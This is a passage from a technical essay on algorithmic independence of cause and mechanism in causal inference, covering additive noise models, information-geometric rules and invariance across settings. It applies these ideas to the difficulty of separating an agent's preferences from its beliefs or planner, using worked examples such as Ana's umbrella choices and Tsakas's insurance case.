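If the source and the machine shared information, we would look for something linking their designs, such as an engineer who built both. When we don't know which variable is the cause, Janzing and Schölkopf recommend preferring the causal direction that needs no such link.

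Their illustration uses two bell curves. For example, suppose a heater is on half the time. Readings from a thermometer beside it form a bell curve with an average of 40 °C when the heater is off and 60 °C when it is on, and a standard deviation of 5 °C in both cases. Knowing that the heater is on half the time does not help to work out either average or the standard deviation.

Now suppose the reading is the cause and the heater's state is the effect. The source must produce readings in two humps, around 40 and 60 °C. The machine must turn the heater on with a probability that rises along an S-shaped curve, from 50 per cent at 50 °C to about 98 per cent at 55 °C. The curve's midpoint lies exactly halfway between the humps, and its steepness depends on their distance and width, so we could work out the machine from the source. A curve with its midpoint at 57 °C would be just as good a machine,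 but the readings taken with the heater on would no longer form a bell curve. The match between source and machine makes this direction suspicious, and we can reject it without examining the other one. If both directions showed such a match, Janzing and Schölkopf would reject both and suspect a hidden common cause, a biased sample or a causal loop.

Janzing and Schölkopf also prove the algorithmic Markov condition from a simple model, in which a short program computes each object from its direct causes and an extra input of its own. But the model assumes that these extra inputs share no information. They acknowledge that using the condition to justify the independence of mechanisms would be circular, and they treat that independence as "a first principle".

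### Additive noise

The best-studied practical methods use additive noise models, Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of X.

Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, N is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + N. Whatever the value of X, Y is then equally likely to match it or to exceed it by 1. Predicting X from Y is different:

| Y | Probability | Possible values of X | Error in predicting X |
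|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 or 1, equally likely | Two values, 1 apart |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 or 2, equally likely | Two values, 1 apart |
| 3 | 1/6 | 2 | None |

When Y is 1, the error in predicting X from Y takes two values whatever we predict, but when Y is 0 it takes only one. The spread of the error depends on Y, so no additive noise model fits from Y to X. In *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009) use such "corners" of the distribution to prove that additive noise models with whole-number values almost always fit in only one direction.

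They also work out exactly when such a model fits in both directions, if X or Y has finitely many values. In one kind of exception, the noise is too small for different values of X to give the same Y. If Y = 2X + N in our example, halving Y and rounding down recovers X exactly, so a model also fits from Y to X. Other exceptions involve variables that go round in a circle, such as wind direction. If Y returned to 0 after 2, our example would have no corners, because every value of Y would leave two equally likely values of X, the same number and the one before it. The model would then fit in both directions.

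The best-known exception for continuous variables is a linear relation in which the cause and the noise are both Gaussian (they follow bell curves). Suppose X and N are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1, and Y = X + N. Then X = Y/2 + M, where M is Gaussian with a variance of ½ and independent of Y. Both directions have additive noise and fit the data equally well.

Curvature removes this symmetry. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, prove that if the cause and the noise are Gaussian, a backward model exists only when f is a straight line. For f(x) = x + x³, the distribution of X given Y changes shape as Y changes, instead of just shifting. They also prove that, for a given smooth f and noise distribution, the distributions of X that permit a backward model form a family with at most three free parameters, whereas distributions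 in general have infinitely many. This result assumes smooth densities that are positive everywhere, along with some mild conditions. A backward model still exists in some odd cases. For example, if f(x) = −x and the cause and the noise both follow a particular Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, a curved backward model fits perfectly.

These theorems rule out a backward model with additive noise, but Y could still cause X through another kind of mechanism. In our example, the source might emit 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the probabilities in the table, and the machine might turn 0 into 0, 1 into 0 or 1, 2 into 1 or 2, and 3 into 2. This would produce the same joint distribution. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (Janzing and Steudel, 2009) argues that this explanation is unlikely because the source would have to match the machine.

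We can see the match by changing the source. If it emitted the four numbers equally often, Y would equal X in two-thirds of the cases where X is 0, half of those where X is 1 and a third of those where X is 2. The difference between Y and X would then depend on X, so it could not be independent noise. This machine produces additive noise only if the four probabilities are in the proportions 1 : 2r : 2r² : r³ for some number r, which is 1 in our example. Describing four probabilities normally takes three numbers, but someone who knew the machine could describe such a source with r alone.

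Janzing and Steudel prove a general version. For a non-constant f, circular variables with a prime number m of values, and a positive probability for every combination of X and Y, they show that

I(P(Y) : P(X | Y)) ≥ K(P(Y)) − 2 log<sub>2</sub> m

up to a constant. If Y has 101 values and its distribution takes 1,000 bits to describe, the last term is about 13 bits. P(Y) and P(X | Y) then share at least 987 bits or so, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if Y were the cause and its mechanism were independent of it.

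However, the bound is weak if P(Y) is simple. The proportions 1 : 2 : 2 : 1 in our example take so few bits to describe that a match would not be remarkable. The same reasoning explains the Gaussian exception. Describing a Gaussian distribution takes only two numbers, its mean and standard deviation, and Janzing and Steudel show that describing P(Y) still takes two numbers if we already know P(X | Y).

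An analyst predicts each variable from the other and chooses the direction in which the errors depend less on the predictor. Mooij and colleagues prove that if exactly one direction has additive noise, this choice converges on that direction as the data grow. They call it an "empirical assumption" that this is also the causal direction, and on their real-world pairs the method was right only 63 per cent of the time, give or take 10 points. The assumption of additive noise may be part of the problem. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) describes additive noise as natural where measurement error blurs a fixed relation, but as a "very substantive assumption" in general, and as less natural for discrete variables, which include choices among a few actions.

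### A rule for relations without noise

If Y is an exact, reversible function of X, there are no errors to compare. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, compare the shape of the function with the distribution of the supposed cause. For an increasing function f that maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, their information-geometric rule infers that X causes Y if

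∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx < 0

and that Y causes X if the integral is positive. Suppose X is uniform and Y = X². The integral is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31 with natural logarithms, so the rule correctly makes X the cause. Squaring is nearly flat close to 0 and crowds values together there, so Y is most common exactly where the reverse function, the square root, is steepest. If Y were the cause, this match would need an explanation.

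*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014) states that the rule assumes the density of the cause is uncorrelated with the logarithm of the slope. Because f rises from 0 to 1 over this interval, its average slope is 1, and the logarithm of that average is 0. An average of logarithms is never above the logarithm of the average, so the average log slope is below 0 unless f is a straight line. Weighting the log slope by an uncorrelated density doesn't change its average, so the integral is also negative in the true direction. If f is a straight line, the integral is 0 and the rule gives no answer.

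### States and laws

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, apply the same idea to physics. They postulate that if s is a system's initial state, M is the mechanism that acts on it, and s was prepared without knowledge of M, then I(s : M) = 0 up to a constant.

One consequence resembles the second law of thermodynamics. Let D be a one-to-one law, which means that different initial states always lead to different final states. Then, up to constants,

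K(s) = K(s | D) = K(D(s) | D) ≤ K(D(s))

By the postulate, if the initial state s and the dynamics D share no information, knowing D does not shorten the description of s. Anyone who knows D can compute either the initial or the final state from the other, so the two states are equally complex given D. Removing the knowledge of D cannot make the shortest description of the final state shorter. The final state is therefore at least as complex as the initial one.

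For example, 10,000 particles on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells might be packed into a corner of 100 by 100 cells. Describing this state takes little more than the two side lengths, or about 13 bits. A patternless scatter of the same particles takes about 81,000 bits. A law that turns the packed state into the scattered one must contain nearly that much information, because D(s) cannot be more complex than s and D combined. The information might be in the detailed shape of rough walls. The reverse law can gather the scattered particles back into the corner only because the scattered state shares roughly 81,000 bits with the law. Someone who did not know the law would have almost no chance of arranging the particles that way.

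Janzing and colleagues derive the independence of cause and mechanism from this postulate by treating the cause as a system's initial state and the effect as its final state. With many copies of the system, P(cause) depends only on the initial states, while P(effect | cause) depends on the law and the surroundings. If the initial states share no information with the law and the surroundings, then P(cause) and P(effect | cause) also share no information. The derivation replaces an assumption about probability distributions with one about the initial states of physical systems.

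### Data from many settings

All the methods above use a single joint distribution. Statisticians usually assume that their data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each record is drawn independently from the same distribution. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) shows that data from many settings can reveal causal structure that such data do not.

Suppose 20 per cent of patients at one hospital have a fever and 60 per cent at another. Doctors at both hospitals diagnose flu in 80 per cent of patients with a fever and 10 per cent of the others. Fever is the cause and the diagnosis is the effect. As with the Austrian and Swiss weather stations, only the distribution of the cause differs between the two places. If we instead divide the data into the distribution of diagnoses and the distribution of fever given the diagnosis, both parts differ. The share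 of patients with a flu diagnosis rises from 24 to 52 per cent, and the share of those patients who have a fever rises from 67 to 92 per cent. An analyst with records from only one hospital, however many, could not see this difference.

The theorem builds on a result by Bruno de Finetti about *exchangeable* records, whose order doesn't affect their joint probability. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable but not independent, since a run of heads makes another head more likely. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if some hidden parameter, such as the coin's bias, had taken a value at random and then determined the probabilities for every record.

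Guo and colleagues consider pairs of records, such as each patient's symptom X and diagnosis Y. They add the condition that, given the symptoms of the patients so far, those patients' diagnoses are independent of the next patient's symptom. They prove that there must then be two statistically independent hidden parameters, one governing P(X) and the other governing P(Y | X). Researchers can therefore test whether the mechanisms are independent.

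The test needs only two patients from each hospital, if there are many hospitals. If symptoms cause diagnoses, the first patient's symptom is independent of the second patient's diagnosis once we know the second patient's symptom. If diagnoses cause symptoms, that symptom and diagnosis are independent once we know the first patient's diagnosis instead. In simulations with binary variables, Guo and colleagues chose the causal direction whose pattern fitted the data better. Their accuracy approached 100 per cent as they raised the number of settings, which correspond to hospitals here, from 100 to 4,000.

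Both mechanisms must vary between settings, or extra independences appear and the guarantee no longer holds. The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects both X and Y. The proof covers only variables with a limited number of categories, although Guo and colleagues expect it to extend to continuous ones. Because the independence is statistical, the theorem does not apply to a single pair of mechanisms in a single setting.

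### From causes to actions

Knowing that X causes Y is not enough to predict what will happen when somebody tries to change X. Causal models represent an action as an *intervention*, which sets one variable and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Real actions may do more than that. For example, people can lower their body mass index by dieting or by surgery, and the two may affect their health differently even if they reach the same index. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) ask what would justify treating such actions as interventions.

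Johnston and colleagues prove an implausible consequence of assuming that Y responds to X in the same way in past records and after one's own action. Under this assumption, a novelist with unlimited sales data on other people's books could learn nothing more about which genre to write in from the sales of 999 books of their own.

They propose a weaker assumption, called *precedent*, that everything the decision maker might do, in whatever circumstances, has happened before in the data, even if the records do not show when. Suppose the records cover people who consulted dieticians, sports coaches or surgeons, and so presumably managed their weight in different ways. If people with the same body mass index die at the same rate in every group, the death rate seems to depend on the index and not on how people reached it.

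The equality between groups could still be a coincidence. Surgery might be less healthy than dieting at the same index, while surgeons' patients were healthier to begin with by exactly enough to hide the difference. The independence of mechanisms makes such exact cancellation unlikely, although Johnston and colleagues must also assume the direction of some causal arrows. They prove that, given precedent, no such fine-tuning and the observed equality between groups, the relation between X and Y in the records also holds after the decision maker acts.

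The theorem requires exact equality between the groups, which no finite set of records can establish. It also requires a hidden variable that captures the unrecorded circumstances and influences X, and Johnston and colleagues do not know how to tell in general whether one exists. If the unrecorded circumstances do not influence X, an action could have side effects that the records do not show. Johnston and colleagues suggest testing the idea on cases with both passive records and reliable experiments.

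### What would make the postulate false

The independence of mechanisms in the world is a postulate that none of these results proves. It fails wherever something adjusts a cause to suit its mechanism. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) gives the example of someone who deliberately picks an input because of its downstream effect. Doctors do this when they learn how patients respond to a drug and prescribe accordingly. The doses they choose cluster where the drug works well, so the distribution of doses contains information about the response curve, even though the dose causes the response. Trial and error or natural selection could also fit a cause to its mechanism without anyone intending it.

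Janzing and Schölkopf would treat this match as evidence of another causal link, here from the response curve to the doctors' choices. That is correct in this case, but inferring a link whenever there is a dependence makes the principle hard to refute, because a hidden link could explain any dependence. A fair test needs pairs of variables where the causal direction is known from other evidence and nothing has adjusted the cause to the mechanism. If the cause and its mechanism shared substantial information in many such pairs, the principle would be false as a general claim. If they shared as much information as the effect and the reverse mechanism do, the principle would also be useless for finding the causal direction.

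No program can compute the shared information this test requires, and finite samples distort it. Janzing and Steudel point out that in a sample of a continuous variable, each value normally appears only once. Listing the values of Y for which we have data on X therefore gives the complete observed distribution of Y, so P(Y) and P(X | Y) appear to share information whatever the causal direction. Researchers therefore have to test a substitute such as additive noise, and when it gives the wrong direction, the substitute may be at fault rather than the principle.

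## Applying the independence condition to one agent's policy

An observer who knows Ana's complete policy could look for a short explanation that fits it and also require that the planner p and the reward function R share almost no algorithmic information, so that I(p:R) ≈ 0. Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider this extra requirement. Janzing and colleagues apply it to a physical system's initial state and its law, but they do not discuss agents. The consequences below follow in a few lines from the two papers' definitions, but they are not published theorems.

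Ana's planner and reward function both refer to umbrellas, rain and three kinds of sky, so a description of one would always help a little in describing the other. We should take this common background as given, as we would when comparing the genomes of two strangers. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions and what each action leads to. I(p:R) then measures only the information p and R share beyond this background.

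### The degenerate pairs pass

Janzing and colleagues also write mutual information as I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x | y*), where y* is the shortest description of y. Since the last term is never negative and mutual information is symmetric, x and y cannot share more information than either one contains. A pair therefore passes the test automatically if either part is trivial.

| Pair | Complexity of the planner | Complexity of the reward function | Shared information |
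|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: (p<sub>π</sub>, 0) | About K(π) | A few bits | A few bits at most |
| Greedy: (p<sub>g</sub>, R<sub>π</sub>) | A few bits | About K(π) | A few bits at most |
| Anti-greedy: (−p<sub>g</sub>, −R<sub>π</sub>) | A few bits | About K(π) | A few bits at most |
| Mirror image: (−p, −R) | About K(p) | About K(R) | Same as for (p, R) |

Ana's true pair may well share more information than the indifferent pair. People learn most about what interests them, so a birdwatcher's planner contains a lot about birdsong and a chess player's contains a lot about openings. Anyone who read such a planner could guess much of the reward function. An observer looking for the pair that shares the least information would then choose the indifferent pair over the true one.

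Wishful thinking affects the two forms of the question differently. The hopeful picnicker's planner p may contain only a short general rule, "raise the probability of whatever R rewards", which would work on any reward function, so p and R can still be independent. But the resulting belief P depends on the utility U, so the same person can violate I(P:U) ≈ 0.

### Reversed and relabelled rewards

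The negated pair (−p, −R) satisfies the independence condition whenever the true pair (p, R) does. Janzing and colleagues use the fact that if a and b are independent, and a short program computes c from b, then a and c are also independent. Very short programs turn R into −R and p into −p. Both operations are reversible, so I(−p:−R) equals I(p:R) up to a constant. The same ambiguity arises in practice in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), where it is handled by starting from a planner that is close to optimal.

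The argument applies to any simple, reversible transformation g of reward functions, not only to changes of sign. Let the new planner first undo g and then apply p. Given g(R), it produces the same policy as p does given R, and the shared information stays the same up to a constant.

Some relabellings don't need a strange planner. Suppose we swap the words "rain" and "dry" in both Ana's beliefs and her reward function. She now loses 10 points for walking without an umbrella in dry weather and none for doing so in the rain. She thinks that a clear sky guarantees rain, that a grey sky makes it 95 per cent likely and that a black sky makes it 50 per cent likely. Her expected losses from leaving the umbrella at home are still 0, 0.5 and 5, so she behaves exactly as before. This Ana maximises expected utility, and her beliefs and utilities are as independent as the real Ana's. We reject this account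 because we assume that people who see a clear sky don't expect rain, which is an assumption about how accurate beliefs are.

### Adding up the two lengths

An observer could describe p and R separately and prefer the pair with the smallest total, K(p) + K(R), instead of adding a test for independence. Information shared by the two parts counts twice in this total, so the total penalises dependence as well as complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann add lengths this way when they take running time into account. They remark that for a degenerate pair, using one program for both parts or a separate program for each makes almost no difference, because one of the parts is trivial.

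We can work out the lowest possible score. A short program computes π from p and R, so no compatible pair can score below K(π), apart from a constant. More precisely, and again up to constants,

K(p) + K(R) = K(π) + K(p,R | π*) + I(p:R)

where π* is the shortest description of the policy. The middle term is whatever the pair contains beyond the policy, and the last is what its two parts share. Both are close to zero for the three degenerate pairs, which therefore reach the minimum.

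Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, the true planner takes 9,000, the true reward function takes 1,500, and the planner and reward function share 100. The true pair scores 10,500. Of the 500 bits above the minimum, 100 are shared information and 400 are information that the policy does not contain, perhaps about which habits are biases. The indifferent pair scores a few bits more than 10,000. If the observer halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, the true pair is about 2<sup>500</sup> times less probable than the indifferent pair.

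Critics of Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the true pair contains almost no information beyond the policy, which would make the middle term negligible. Even then, the true pair would only tie with the degenerate ones, and only if its parts were independent. Adding the independence term can never make the true pair rank above them.

### What the condition rules out

The condition does exclude some bad explanations. One is the pair (p<sub>π</sub>, R<sub>π</sub>), in which Ana follows π whatever she wants, and also wants to follow π. One program can generate both parts from a single copy of the policy, so their joint complexity is close to the minimum and a simplicity test alone would accept them. But the planner and the reward function each contain the whole policy, so they share about K(π) bits and fail the independence condition.

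The independence condition also excludes the hybrid that divides Ana's mornings into odd and even dates. She follows the same umbrella rule on every date, so the planner and the reward function both contain that rule. A hybrid would satisfy the condition if it separated unrelated habits instead, with the planner determining what she does about umbrellas and the reward function rewarding her usual chess moves.

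Scrambling gives a cleaner example. A reward function written as a string of binary digits can be scrambled by tossing a coin for each digit and flipping the digit if the coin lands heads. The record of the tosses, with 1 for heads, is the *key*. A planner that contains the key can unscramble the reward function and then proceed as the true planner would, so this planner and the scrambled reward function together fit the policy. If the reward function is the patterned string from earlier, 0101010101010101, and the key is 1101000110101110, the scrambled version is 1000010011111011. Neither the key nor the scrambled string has an obvious pattern on its own, but compared digit by digit, they alternately agree and disagree.

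For longer strings, we can calculate how much information the two parts share. Suppose the true reward function has 1,000 digits but a complexity of 200 bits, and is independent of the true planner p and of the key.

| | Complexity in bits |
|---|---|
| Scrambled reward function | 1,000 |
| Planner with the key | K(p) + 1,000 |
| Both together | K(p) + 1,000 + 200 |
| Shared information | 800 |

For a reward function of n digits, the shared information is about n − K(R) bits, and it comes entirely from the pattern in the true reward function. If that function had no pattern, with K(R) = 1,000, the scrambled pair would share no information and would pass the independence condition.

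Simplicity alone excludes the scrambled pair, whether or not the reward function has a pattern, so the independence condition is the weaker of the two filters here. The scrambled pair's joint complexity is 1,000 bits higher than the true pair's because the key adds 1,000 unnecessary digits.

### An independent pair for every policy

Adding a rule that neither part may be trivial would remove the three degenerate pairs, and the independence condition would remove many of the hybrids that take their place. However, for any sufficiently complex policy, a different construction satisfies both requirements.

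We can split the shortest program that outputs the policy into two halves, storing the first in the planner and the second in the digits of the reward function. The second half fits because rewards may take any value from −1 to 1. The planner reads those digits, joins them to its own half and runs the resulting program, stopping after a very long fixed time if there is no output. Given this reward function, the planner produces the policy.

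The two halves share almost no information. If they shared much, we could use the overlap to shorten the program, which is already as short as possible. For a program of a million bits, the overlap is at most a few dozen bits, apart from the usual constant. The planner and the reward function are also about equally complex, and their total complexity is within a similar margin of the minimum score.

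The numbers in this reward function are half of a computer program and do not represent preferences. Yet the pair is independent, balanced and nearly as short as any pair can be, so an observer who required all three properties could still choose it. This holds whether the agent is Ana, a chess computer or a thermostat with a long enough list of settings. The condition I(p:R) ≈ 0 therefore does not single out the true reward–planner pair, even up to rescaling.

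### Two hidden causes

The theorems about cause and effect do not help here because they start with much more information. A table of altitudes and temperatures determines both parts of each division, so the independence condition is only needed to choose between two complete candidates. But preferences and beliefs are both hidden causes of an agent's behavior, and an observer can invent either one to suit the other.

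*Blind source separation* is a closer match. For example, several people talk at once, several microphones record them, and the task is to recover each voice from the recordings. *Independent component analysis* does this by looking for statistically independent signals that could have produced the recordings. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reviews when this works. If every microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, and at most one voice has a Gaussian distribution, the method recovers the voices up to their order and scale.

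Those two exceptions are harmless when separating voices, but not when separating an agent's preferences from its beliefs. "Order" means that the method does not tell us which signal belongs to which speaker, so an observer might separate preferences from beliefs without knowing which was which. "Scale" includes multiplication by a negative number, which leaves a recording sounding much the same but reverses the preferences that a reward function describes.

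If the mixing is not a simple weighted sum, even this result no longer holds. The earlier ranking of weather stations by their warmth at each altitude shows why. If we rank the altitudes too, the two rankings are independent and evenly spread, whatever processes produced the altitudes and temperatures. Gresele and colleagues point out that this kind of construction gives independent components even if the original sources were not independent. The components fit the data perfectly but may be mixtures of the true sources.

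Gresele and colleagues then ask whether the independence of cause and mechanism would rule out the false solution. The information-geometric rule they use requires the density of the cause to be uncorrelated with the logarithm of the mechanism's slope. An evenly spread cause has a constant density, which is uncorrelated with everything, so the false solution passes. The rule works for cause and effect because the observed cause has an informative distribution, but an observer who can choose the cause can choose one with an uninformative distribution. The indifferent pair passes in the same way because its reward function is zero everywhere.

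The proposed remedy, *independent mechanism analysis*, applies independence to how different sources affect the recordings. A small change in one source should move the recordings perpendicular to the movement produced by any other source. For example, a ship's position depends on its distance and direction from a lighthouse. Changing the distance moves the ship towards or away from the lighthouse, and changing the direction moves it sideways, so the two influences are perpendicular everywhere.

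This rules out a large class of false solutions. Gresele and colleagues prove that solutions built from rankings always violate the condition when the recordings depend on one another. They also generated 1,000 random mixtures of two sources, and the ranking solution violated the condition in every case. With five or seven sources, most of their trained models fitted the data well whether or not they used the condition, but those that used it came closer to the true sources. Most of the mixtures in these tests satisfied the condition by design, which favoured the method.

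*Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) shows that, when there are many more recorded quantities than sources, the independence condition follows from assuming that the process behind the data is typical and not finely tuned. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) shows that under this condition one can at best recover the sources up to their order and a separate relabelling of each, and that some exceptional false solutions remain.

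Ana's decision does not satisfy the condition. A 10 per cent increase in the loss from a soaking raises her expected loss by 10 per cent under both grey and black skies. A 10 per cent increase in her estimated chance of rain under grey skies raises only the expected loss under grey skies. If we plot the logarithms of the two expected losses on perpendicular axes, the first change moves the point diagonally and the second moves it along one axis. The angle between these directions is 45 degrees rather than the required 90. If we consider only grey mornings, the two changes have exactly the same effect, so the angle is zero.

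The observer also has too little data. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so on a grey morning the logarithms of Ana's belief and her dislike of getting wet do add together, like two voices at a microphone. But the observer has only one such sum, neither term changes from one grey morning to the next, and the observer learns only whether the sum is above a threshold.

Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, attribute many of the successes of causal discovery and source separation to variation between settings. They also prove that for two variables with no hidden common cause, variation in either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism is enough to identify the causal structure. Data from enough hospitals would therefore suffice even if the hospitals differed only in how many patients have a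 fever. One agent with fixed preferences and beliefs provides neither kind of variation, although a group of agents might.

### A policy depends on the world around it

We also need to be careful about which parts of an agent the principle covers. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a shopkeeper would set a different price if customers became more sensitive to prices, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider.

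Kenton and colleagues represent this in a *mechanised causal graph*, a diagram with one node for each variable and another for the mechanism that produces it. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

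The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of the change. The two probabilities swap, and the mouse tries to go left instead. The diagram therefore has arrows to the mouse's decision rule from the mechanism that places the cheese and from the mechanism of the ice.

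A further experiment shows which variable the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so position mattered to it only because it affected the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments recovers the correct diagram if, among other assumptions, agents always maximise expected utility and know about every change. However, the diagram does not show whether the mouse likes cheese, because a mouse that avoided cheese would respond to the same changes by going the other way, which would produce the same arrows.

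An agent's decision rule violates the independence of mechanisms almost by definition. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle, and the methods based on it, apply only when no agents help generate the data. For their own proofs, they keep a weaker version that allows only decisions to respond to what they affect. The mechanism that determines the mouse's values can then be independent of the ice, even though the mouse's policy depends on both.

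By the same reasoning, Ana's policy cannot be independent of her preferences or her beliefs, because it depends on both, but her preferences and beliefs might be independent of each other. The mouse's diagram cannot represent this possibility because it has no separate node for beliefs. It didn't need one, since the mouse knows how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. To represent Ana's mistake about grey mornings, we would have to add a node for what she believes.

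Even when preferences and beliefs are independent, once we know the policy we can infer something about one from the other. Ana leaves her umbrella at home on grey mornings. If we then learn that she loses 10 points when she gets soaked, we can infer that she puts the chance of rain at no more than 0.1. If she lost 1.25 points, as Ben does, the limit would be 0.8. An observer who starts from the behaviour must therefore check whether a proposed P and U are independent without taking the policy as given.

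A policy that no longer adapts still carries information about the environment in which it arose. A thermostat does not change its behavior if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. If an environment has n states and m actions, and all possible ways for actions to lead from state to state are equally likely beforehand, the policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits.

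*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about single objects, without assuming a probability distribution over environments. Suppose a regulator makes the record of some quantity simpler by Δ bits, as a thermostat does when it turns an erratic temperature into a steady one. The probability of a particular world and regulator that share M bits of information is then at most a constant times 2<sup>M−Δ</sup>. If the regulator simplifies the record by 100 bits and shares only 20 bits with the world, the bound is that constant times 2<sup>−80</sup>, so successful regulation makes shared information likely.

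This creates a difficulty for beliefs as well as policies. Good beliefs contain information about the world, and preferences may too, since people come to like the food and weather they grew up with. Beliefs and preferences could then share information because both reflect the same surroundings. The observer would have to take a description of those surroundings as given, as with the encyclopaedia article behind the two essays.

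### Why a mind might keep the two apart

None of this gives any reason to expect separate preferences and beliefs. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai asks why people have them. The usual mathematical representation of the two, in which an agent weighs each outcome's utility by its probability, requires what decision theorists call the independence axiom, which is unrelated to independent mechanisms. Under this axiom, what you prefer to happen in one possible world does not depend on what happens in the others. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which fruit you get. If you prefer getting an apple to an orange on heads when tails gets you an apple, you must also prefer the apple on heads when tails gets you an orange. Dai thinks human preferences satisfy the axiom at least approximately, and finds it puzzling that they do.

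In the discussion below the essay, Dai offers two tentative reasons why a mind might use one probability function and one utility function rather than the two probability functions of Nesov's alternative. One is that a mind has to revise its probabilities whenever it learns something, and having only one probability function halves that work.

The other reason is that common priors make communication easier. If Ana and Ben start from the same prior beliefs and trust each other, Ana can tell Ben how likely she now thinks rain is, and he can use that figure without hearing her evidence. If their priors differed, he would need all her evidence to work out his own answer. Dai suggests that evolution may therefore have favoured common priors and moved as many of the differences between people as possible into their utilities.

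Other commenters doubt that brains work this way. One gives the example of a dog that stops barking after someone pokes it with a hot poker. Its brain may simply have weakened the connections that lead to barking, which is not clearly a change in either beliefs or values, although we could say that the dog still dislikes pain and now believes that barking causes it. Another commenter replies that a model with beliefs and values can be useful without matching the brain's wiring, since knowing that an animal likes food and dislikes pain explains a lot of its behaviour.

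Dai's reasons support the claim that beliefs and values are stored separately better than the claim that their contents are independent. A company may keep its maps and sales targets in different filing cabinets, yet draw detailed maps only of the regions where it wants to sell. Similarly, a mind that could revise its beliefs without changing its values could still form most of its beliefs while pursuing those values. But the communication argument implies, more specifically, that people with the same evidence should differ more in what they want than in what they believe.

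Published proposals do not apply algorithmic independence to the division between an agent's preferences and its beliefs. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) applies it between decisions, to the feedback a learning agent receives about each one, so that the agent can change how it makes one decision without disturbing the others.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues come closer in an essay on causal models of agency. They describe a man who waters his lawn because it makes the grass green, and who would water it less if someone planted grass that needed less water. They mention in a footnote that one can infer causal relations from algorithmic information, which helps when nobody can intervene on the mechanisms. This would often be true of a person's preferences and beliefs, but in the footnote they do not suggest using the idea to tell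 the two apart.

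## Proofs for agents observed under varying information, tastes and tasks

When an agent's wants and beliefs never change, an observer sees only behaviour produced by one fixed combination of the two. But people hear forecasts, change their tastes and take on new tasks. If each change affects only wants or only beliefs, the observer may be able to infer both from how behaviour shifts. Economists and machine-learning researchers have proved how much can be inferred this way, nearly always assuming that they know how the agent reasons. Their results therefore apply mainly to the utility–belief question, in which only P and U are unknown.

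### Choices reveal only a product

For an agent who maximises expected utility, the probability of a state affects choices only by multiplying the utilities in that state. Suppose we double Ana's odds of rain and halve every utility she has in the rain. Every product of probability and utility changes by the same factor, so she makes the same choices.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, adapts an example from letters between the decision theorists Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. A man is paralysed, and his wife does not know whether he will recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, a net gain of $90,000. If an extra dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. In an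 earlier version of the paper, Tsakas (2023) calculates that if she instead puts his chance at 10 per cent, a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he does not.

Savage's 1954 theory gives every agent a unique set of probabilities, but only by assuming that the utility of a consequence does not depend on the state in which it occurs. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the uniqueness therefore does not come from the agent's choices. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he would accept it until someone found a better solution. Part of his assumption can be tested, because it requires an agent to rank prizes the same way in every state. A wife whose husband is ill passes this test if she prefers more money to less whether or not he recovers, but that does not show that an extra dollar is worth the same to her in both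 cases.

The mistake does not affect our predictions of which insurance she will buy, because every compatible pair of beliefs and utilities gives the same prediction, but it matters if we want to know whether she will book a holiday for next summer. Paying her for an accurate forecast does not reliably reveal her beliefs. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the most popular method, the payment falls with the square of the forecast's error. By Tsakas's formula, the wife would report a 90 per cent chance of recovery while believing it is 10 per cent, because that report brings her money in the state where she values it most.

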